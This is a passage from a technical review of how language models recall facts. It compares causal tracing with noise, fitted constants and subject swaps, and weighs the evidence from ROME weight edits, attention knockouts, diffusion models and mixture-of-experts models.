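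The results therefore still support an early contribution from MLPs across the subject, but they give weaker evidence that it is located only at the last token. This is possibly because noise leaves traces of the name at the other tokens, which the restored outputs at the last token can combine with. The constant leaves no such traces. The comparison is also rough, because restoring the whole name at once can have a larger effect than the summed effects of restoring each token separately. The appendix also doesn't give the layer for each of the four MLP figures. It discusses them in connection with layers 10 to 20, but if a window included the first MLP, part of its effect would come from recognizing tokens.

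Token replacement points the other way, since in Zhang and Nanda's comparison it gave the last subject token a larger lead than noise did.

The constant also changes the results for attention at the subject's tokens. With windows of nine layers, noise gives slightly positive effects from layer 0 to layer 30, while the constant gives strong effects in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30. Attention in the early layers could be assembling the name, as later work on GPT-J suggested, but attention in layers 25 to 30 has no role in Meng and colleagues' hypothesis.

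### What the fitting builds in

The high peaks under the constant are partly a product of the method. Li and Janson choose a separate constant for each component they restore so that the patched run comes as close as possible to the clean one, and the noise is not fitted in this way.

Suppose one constant gives "Paris" a probability of 10% before an attention layer is restored and 14% afterwards, and another gives 6% and 16%. Fitting selects the second because 16% is closer to the clean value, so the layer's measured effect is 10 points instead of 4. An experimenter could inflate noise results in the same way by trying many draws and keeping, for each component, the draw that made it look most useful.

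Testing on separate prompts shows that the constant works on new facts, but it doesn't remove this advantage, because the constant was still selected to favour one component. A fairer comparison would fit a single constant without restoring anything and use it for every component. Until someone runs that comparison, we won't know how much of the rise from 20.2% to 42.6% comes from the fitting.

The low effects are more convincing because fitting tends to improve the patched run for every window, yet windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recover only 1.7% on average. Fitting would also tend to raise the effect for MLPs at the last subject token, but it fell from 19.3% to 11.1%.

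Li and Janson tested whether fitted constants can create abilities in components that don't have them. On the task with names, random circuits had an average loss of 2.72 even with fitted constants, compared with 0.18 for the circuits found by their search. They fitted the constants for both kinds of circuit for only 200 rounds instead of the usual 10,000, although a smaller test suggested that longer fitting wouldn't help the random circuits much. The results make it unlikely that a constant could produce recall in components that have none, but they don't measure how much fitting can enlarge a real effect.

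The method also needs a set of prompts to fit on and a new fit for every layer, window and position. But it doesn't need a replacement subject of the same length as the original, since one vector can fill any number of token positions.

### Matched images instead of noise

Noise gave the weaker peak in arithmetic, and it also failed to pick out the middle layers in an experiment with images. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues) tested BLIP and LLaVA, two models that answer questions about images. The researchers replaced an image with one that differed in one respect, such as showing a goat lying on grass instead of a puppy. They used existing datasets of animals and actions, objects in different states, and facial expressions. To corrupt the text, they replaced both answer options with options of the same token length from another question.

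Restoring MLP outputs had its main effects in early and middle layers when the researchers used matched images, but only the last MLP layer stood out when they added Gaussian noise to the image. They also had an image generator alter one property of a picture, for example turning a man sitting on sand into a man sitting on a chair. The resulting map was very similar to the one from matched photographs.

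They conclude that noise is unreliable, partly because earlier work had shown the importance of middle-layer MLPs. But one of the works they cite for this is by Meng and colleagues, who used noise to find those layers. The agreement between photographs and generated images is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on assuming which layers should matter.

The model has to identify whether the image shows a puppy or a goat, and the question already includes both words, so this task isn't factual recall either.

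### Facts in text and speech

*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) used noise on the subject rather than a swap or a constant. The researchers converted about 1,000 of Meng and colleagues' prompts into synthetic speech and kept those SpiritLM could answer. With written prompts, the model showed clear effects at the subject's tokens and at the end of the prompt, almost identical to those in the text-only model it was built on. With spoken prompts, the effects were much weaker and more spread out, though still visible around the subject.

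The researchers suggest that speech activates the recall mechanism less readily. The quality of the speech may complicate this explanation, since an automatic transcriber got 19% of the words wrong, although names are hard to transcribe in any case. Errors in locating the name in the audio may also complicate it, because being off by a few tokens would leave part of the name without noise or add noise to neighbouring tokens. A spoken replacement subject would rarely have the same number of audio tokens as the original. A fitted constant would avoid this mismatch and could show whether the weak effects depend on the noise.

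### Subject swaps since 2025

Few recent studies show where recall peaks when the experimenter swaps subjects. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) patches between pairs such as "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of" in Llama and Qwen models, in blocks of eight or nine layers. Because the goal is to teach models to predict the outcome of a patch, the researchers balanced the examples so that no combination of layer and token was too common. This balancing would obscure any peak in the final dataset.

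*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) also uses token replacement, on a model with several parallel residual streams. Only 65 of CounterFact's 21,919 prompts passed the paper's test of whether the model knew the fact. The researchers instead measured changes in the whole output distribution, so their results are more about next-word prediction in general than about recall.

*Beyond Importance* (2026) reports the most informative swap experiment, which exchanges component outputs between matched factual prompts. Attention in layer 9 responded mainly to the subject. Its sensitivity score fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when both prompts had the same subject, but hardly changed when they had the same relation. This fits the late site. The other prominent component, the first MLP, responded to the relation, such as whether the sentence was about citizenship or about what someone performs.

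Zero ablation ranked that first MLP ninth among 24 groups of components, while a measure combining swaps with deletion ranked it first. Swapping its output had 2.3 times the effect of zeroing it. Spoofing is a simple possible explanation, since an output from another prompt can make later layers process the question as if it were about a different relation, and zeroing the output can't. The experiment didn't find a comparable role for late MLPs, and its main results don't single out the middle MLPs at the subject.

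*Too Late to Recall* (2025) is one of two other recent studies that place the early site across the subject's tokens. It uses attribution patching, which estimates patching effects from gradients instead of running every patch. In all the language models it tests, the important components are early MLP and attention layers across the subject's tokens, followed by middle-to-late layers at the last token. Attribution patching works with different kinds of corruption, so this agreement is stronger evidence about the location than about the choice between noise and token swaps.

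*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restores whole hidden states in a model that fills in masked words. Restoring the subject's states has an effect of 0.7 to 0.9 from about layer 1 to layer 24, and the effect moves to the masked position between layers 25 and 28. Restoring only the attention outputs at the subject has a large effect only in layer 0. Like other maps of hidden states, this one shows where the information is but doesn't identify the layer that retrieves the fact.

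## Evidence from weight edits, knockouts and rephrased prompts

Noise, token replacement and fitted constants all corrupt the subject of the prompt. Other experiments leave the subject intact but change the model's weights, block its attention or delete the outputs of some layers. If middle-layer MLPs recall facts at the last subject token, these experiments should also locate recall there.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

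Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis about where GPT-2 XL recalls facts with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a single weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME treats the second matrix $W$ of one middle-layer MLP as a memory that turns keys into values, and edits it in three steps:

1. It runs the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the activations that enter $W$ at the last token of the name. This average is the key, $k_*$.
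2. It searches for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it at that token. A second term in the search limits changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains a landmark.
3. It changes $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, while disturbing the layer's other keys as little as possible.

The new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

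where $C$ describes the keys that the layer receives on ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$.

On 10,000 test records, the model gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after a ROME edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so getting the model to produce the answer isn't strong evidence about where it stores facts. Meng and colleagues put more weight on whether the new fact carried over to other wordings and did not spread to other subjects. On CounterFact, ROME achieved both, while the other methods sacrificed one for the other. Because the traces had suggested which layer and token to edit, the researchers took this success as confirmation that middle-layer MLPs store facts.

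This argument is weak at its second step, because the search accepts a vector that produces "Paris" even if it resembles nothing the layer normally outputs. A successful edit therefore shows that the layer's output can control the answer, but not that the layer originally supplied "Seattle".

*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents software that converts the residual stream after each layer of GPT-2 XL into a ranking of next tokens, as if that layer were the last. For "Elon Musk was born in", the unedited model ranked "South" (for South Africa) first from layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, the model already ranked "Germany" first at layer 24. This is one example, but it suggests that an edited fact can reach the output by a different route from the original.

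### Tracing effects and edit success

If edits work because they overwrite a stored fact, they should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly.

For each fact, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers in a noised run and measured how much of the lost probability returned. At each layer, they took the highest effect across token positions. They then edited the same fact with ROME at nine layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the maximum possible rise.

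At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

The researchers also used regressions to predict edit success from the choice of layer, the tracing effect, or both. The table shows how much of the variation in edit success each regression explained, for ROME and for constrained fine-tuning, which limits how much any weight can change.

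| Goal of the edit | Method | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | ROME | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Erase the true answer | ROME | 85.7% | 1.9% | 85.8% |
| Strengthen the true answer | ROME | 88.0% | 2.0% | 88.0% |
| Produce the true answer from a noised subject | ROME | 42.2% | 0.4% | 42.5% |
| Produce the true answer from a noised subject | Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4% | 10.0% | 66.6% |

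The last goal has little practical use. Hase and colleagues included it because, like causal tracing, it involves trying to recover the right answer from a noised subject. Across the five goals and four editing methods (the other two methods were MEMIT and fine-tuning of a single layer), knowing the tracing effect helped most with this goal, by 3.2 percentage points.

The first row is less informative than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain after the regression accounted for layer. Paraphrased prompts are a better test because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in ROME's success on them, leaving much more for tracing to explain. Adding the tracing effect raised the figure only to 30.3%.

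Random noise could also hide a relationship by making the tracing effect of a single fact unreliable. Hase and colleagues report a noise standard deviation of 0.094, nearly four times the level that Meng and colleagues reported for GPT-J. But Hase and colleagues obtained the same result when they located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero on the clean prompt, which involves no random noise. They also found no positive correlation when they used only the tracing effect at the last subject token. Their results were similar with GPT-2 XL and with a second dataset of factual questions.

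To check whether most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit reaches part of them, the researchers selected the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing explained 2.0% of the variation in ROME's success on these facts, hardly more than before.

### Why a poor predictor can still locate facts

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing and editing answer different questions, not that causal tracing is wrong. Researchers use tracing to find which activations carry information about a fact. To edit the fact, they need to know where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. On this view, the noise map is neither confirmed by the success of ROME nor refuted by the missing correlation.

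They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," and suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers over five or ten others, including later ones.

Hase and colleagues' hypothesis is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle-layer MLP could hold any fact. Meng and colleagues based their conjecture on evidence that layers are largely interchangeable, but Hase and colleagues find their own hypothesis surprising because research they cite shows that arbitrarily swapping layers greatly damages performance.

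Editing results still give some support for the choice of token. Hase and colleagues note that ROME works better on average at the last subject token than at other tokens, which is consistent with the tracing results. They caution that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence. Averages can agree even when tracing gives no information about individual facts, because edits may work best and traces may show the largest effects in the same region for unrelated reasons.

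### Blocking the route from the subject

Knockout experiments test more directly how the model recalls a fact, because they remove part of the computation while leaving the prompt intact. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) applied them to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly.

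They first stopped the last position from attending to the subject's tokens by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the corresponding weights zero. They did this in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the relation's words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to collect information about the relation first and about the subject later.

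Knockouts also have side effects, because blocking the first token of a prompt disrupts the model whatever that token is, and many of the prompts begin with the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first token visible, blocking the rest of the subject lowered the probability by up to 40%. The subject still mattered in the same range of layers, but part of the original drop was unrelated to the fact.

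They then varied which subject token the last position could attend to in GPT-2 XL. If it could attend only to the last subject token, the prediction usually remained intact. If it could attend only to another token of the name, the probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. This is good evidence, without using noise, that information about the subject passes to later positions from the last subject token.

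Attention can carry the outputs of MLPs at "iff" or "el" to the last token of "Eiffel Tower" before the final position attends to it. The knockout therefore doesn't show that all the processing happens at that last token, and it is compatible with Zhang and Nanda's finding that MLPs at earlier subject tokens also contribute.

### What the early MLPs add

Geva and colleagues converted the hidden state at the last subject token into a ranking of vocabulary tokens to see what information it contained. They measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words, and called it the attributes rate.

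For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens at layer 25 of GPT-2 XL included "Jr", "era" and "Clarence". By layer 35 they included "NHL", "Rangers" and "Oilers". Across all subjects, the attributes rate at the last subject token rose to almost 50% in the upper layers.

The researchers then set the outputs of ten consecutive MLP layers at that token to zero and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Removing early MLP layers lowered the rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. This supports the claim that MLPs do more than attention to retrieve information about the subject. It supports the "middle layers" part of the claim less well, because removing early layers did the most damage. They conclude that facts are spread across the early MLPs as well as the middle ones.

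The 88% figure may overstate how much factual information these layers retrieve, because zeroed outputs can disrupt later layers and the earliest windows include the general-purpose first MLP. The attributes rate also measures related words rather than the answer to a particular question. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that reading hidden states as vocabulary tokens is approximate, especially in early layers.

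MLPs also aren't more important than attention in every model. In the Qwen-based models that Choe and colleagues tested, removing early attention did more damage than removing early MLPs. This result agrees with their noise traces, where the attention effects were concentrated in the fourth layer, but not with their severing test.

### Attention extracts the answer

Under the 2022 hypothesis, the MLPs recall a fact and attention only copies it to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues tested this by converting each attention layer's output at the last position into a ranking of tokens. They counted an extraction when the model's eventual answer ranked first.

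| Condition in GPT-2 XL | Prompts with an extraction in at least one layer |
|---|---|
| Attention, nothing blocked | 68.2% |
| Attention, only the last subject token and the last position visible | 44.4% |
| Attention, non-subject tokens blocked | 31.5% |
| Attention, subject tokens blocked | 30.2% |
| MLPs at the last position | 31.3% |

These extractions come mainly from attention, though some come from late MLPs. The rates were higher in GPT-J, at 76.7% for attention and 41% for MLPs.

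In the subject's hidden state, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average out of roughly 50,000 tokens, and attention moved it to first place. This suggests that attention does more than copy a finished answer, which should already rank near the top. The hidden state for "Beats Music" may instead contain many facts about the company, from which attention selects "Apple" when the question is about its owner. Because 1,000th is an average, some answers may have ranked much higher before attention acted.

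Attention may supply some of the facts. Geva and colleagues looked for heads whose weights associate a token in the subject's name with the answer, such as one that maps "iPod" to "Apple". They found such a head for 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% of those in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these associations were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

A match between weights weakens the claim that recall is complete once the subject's MLPs have run, but it doesn't show that the head used that association on the prompt, since heads receive processed hidden states rather than raw token embeddings. To test whether this processing matters, the researchers fed attention the subject's hidden states from earlier layers, and the share of prompts with an extraction fell by up to 50%. Attention therefore seems to depend on the early MLPs, even if it does more than copy their output.

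### The same site in diffusion models

In GPT-2 XL, the last subject token is the first position that can receive information from the whole name. A masked diffusion model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, so even the first token of "Eiffel Tower" can receive information from the last. If the last subject token matters only because the name is complete there, it should lose its special role in such a model.

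*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that the early MLP site at the last subject token largely persists in masked diffusion models. With noise corruption, it appeared in both of the main models, LLaDA and Dream. LLaDA is the better test because its developers trained it from scratch, whereas Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and could have inherited the site.

The effects were weaker than in ordinary models. Among the facts each model predicted most confidently, the early site in LLaDA recovered at most 31% of the probability lost to noise, compared with 86% in a LLaMA model of the same size. The gap remained for facts that both models predicted with similar confidence.

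They checked the layers with two methods that don't use noise. The first multiplies an MLP's output $m$ by the gradient of the answer's log probability:

$$\alpha = m \cdot \frac{\partial \log P(o)}{\partial m}$$

The first method estimates how far the log probability would fall if the output were zero. The second method sets ten neighbouring MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero and measures the actual fall. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of the layers matched the ranking from noise tracing. A value of 1 means the order was the same.

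| Compared with noise tracing | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| MLP knockout | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Success of edits | 0.98 | 0.33 |

The agreement shows that, in these two models, noise doesn't produce the preference for early-to-middle layers at this token. In Meng and colleagues' comparison in GPT-2 XL, by contrast, a different gradient method gave scattered maps.

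The correlations overstate how precisely the results agree. Neighbouring ten-layer windows share nine layers, so all the curves are smooth. Curves that fall from the early layers to the late ones will therefore have similar rankings even if their peaks differ by a few layers. The two checks also overlap, since the gradient method estimates what the knockout measures. The researchers ran the knockout only at the last subject token, so only the gradient method separately checks the choice of token.

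The last row supports Hase and colleagues' distinction between locating and editing. In Dream, edits still worked well in layers where the tracing effect had already fallen. The high figure for LLaDA doesn't contradict their result, because it comes from comparing averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues compared single facts.

In another diffusion model, DiffuGPT-m, the tracing effect peaked at the first subject token, but edits succeeded more often at the last subject token (91%) than at the first (62%). It was the only one of six additional models, three of them diffusion models, whose tracing effect didn't peak at the last subject token.

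### Rephrasing the same fact

If a trace shows where the model stores a fact, rewording the prompt shouldn't change the result, since the weights stay the same. Benz and colleagues reworded prompts for GPT-2 XL and recorded which layer noise tracing selected.

| Prompt | Answer | Traced layer |
|---|---|---|
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
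| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | Seattle | 14 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |

The second and third Eiffel Tower prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", and in GPT-2 XL later words can't affect the activations at earlier tokens. So the model's clean computation at the subject, including anything it retrieves there, is identical in the two prompts. The move from layer 16 to layer 20 must come from how the model uses that information after reading the rest of the sentence, or from random variation in the noise.

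Benz and colleagues don't report how far the layer moves when the same prompt receives new noise, so we can't distinguish between these explanations. The prompts are also few and were chosen to demonstrate a software tool. The researchers found similar patterns for other facts but say firm conclusions would need a more thorough investigation.

The results weaken a claim about a single layer more than a claim about a range of layers. All six fall between layers 12 and 20, around the average peaks that Meng and colleagues found at layers 15 and 17. Benz and colleagues also report that the results tended to converge on a similar part of the model but did not identify a single layer.

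The Space Needle prompts also show how context can supply an answer. In the two prompts ending in "in downtown", "Seattle" was already among the ten highest-ranked tokens at layer 2 or 3, long before the traced layer, but it didn't appear that early in the prompt ending in "of". The researchers suggest that the model was associating "downtown" with "Seattle", which would help it reach the right answer without retrieving anything about the landmark.

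### Patches from the wrong fact

A remaining concern is that noise puts the model in an unusual state, so restoring any clean activation might partly repair the run just by making that state less unusual, whatever information the activation carries. Recovering the answer "Paris" would then be weak evidence of where the model recalls the city.

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* includes a control for this. For each token, Qwen3 uses 8 of the 128 expert MLPs in each layer, and Mixtral uses 2 of 8.

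In Qwen3, restoring the whole block at layer 44 raised the logit difference between the right and wrong answers by 0.901 on average. The researchers then isolated the contribution of one expert, number 69. They subtracted its output in the noised run from its output in the clean run and added the difference to the noised block:

$$\delta = c_{\text{clean}} - c_{\text{noised}}$$

This patch raised the logit difference by 0.463 when it came from the same fact and lowered it by 0.032 when it came from a different fact. Moving the expert's output from its noised to its clean value therefore doesn't repair the run by itself.

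Most of the 0.463 came from a rise of 0.394 in the right answer's logit, and the rest from a fall of 0.069 in the wrong answer's. The right answer became more probable in 67.2% of cases, but it never became the model's top prediction.

The researchers ran the control at the last position of the prompt, in layer 44 of 48, just before the model produces its answer. An expert there may promote "Paris" or "Virginia" directly, in which case a patch from another fact would promote the wrong word. The control therefore supports the claim about the late site but does not show whether clean MLP outputs at the last subject token repair a noised run in a more general way. Individual results may also be unreliable because the researchers drew noise only once per fact, although the large average gap is harder to explain by chance.

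The experiment also shows that a successful patch of a whole block can reflect one prominent expert or the combined work of several. In Qwen3, Expert 69 accounted for 51.4% of the block's average effect, so the other experts also contributed. In Mixtral, restoring the block at layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.457, but the expert the researchers had singled out in advance contributed only 0.099, less than the other active expert. The two selected experts together did better than other pairs from the same layer.

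Copying middle-layer MLP outputs from the Colosseum prompt into the noisy Eiffel Tower run would extend the control to the disputed early site. If this made "Rome" more likely, the outputs would carry information that distinguishes the two landmarks, though that information could be the landmark's identity rather than its city.
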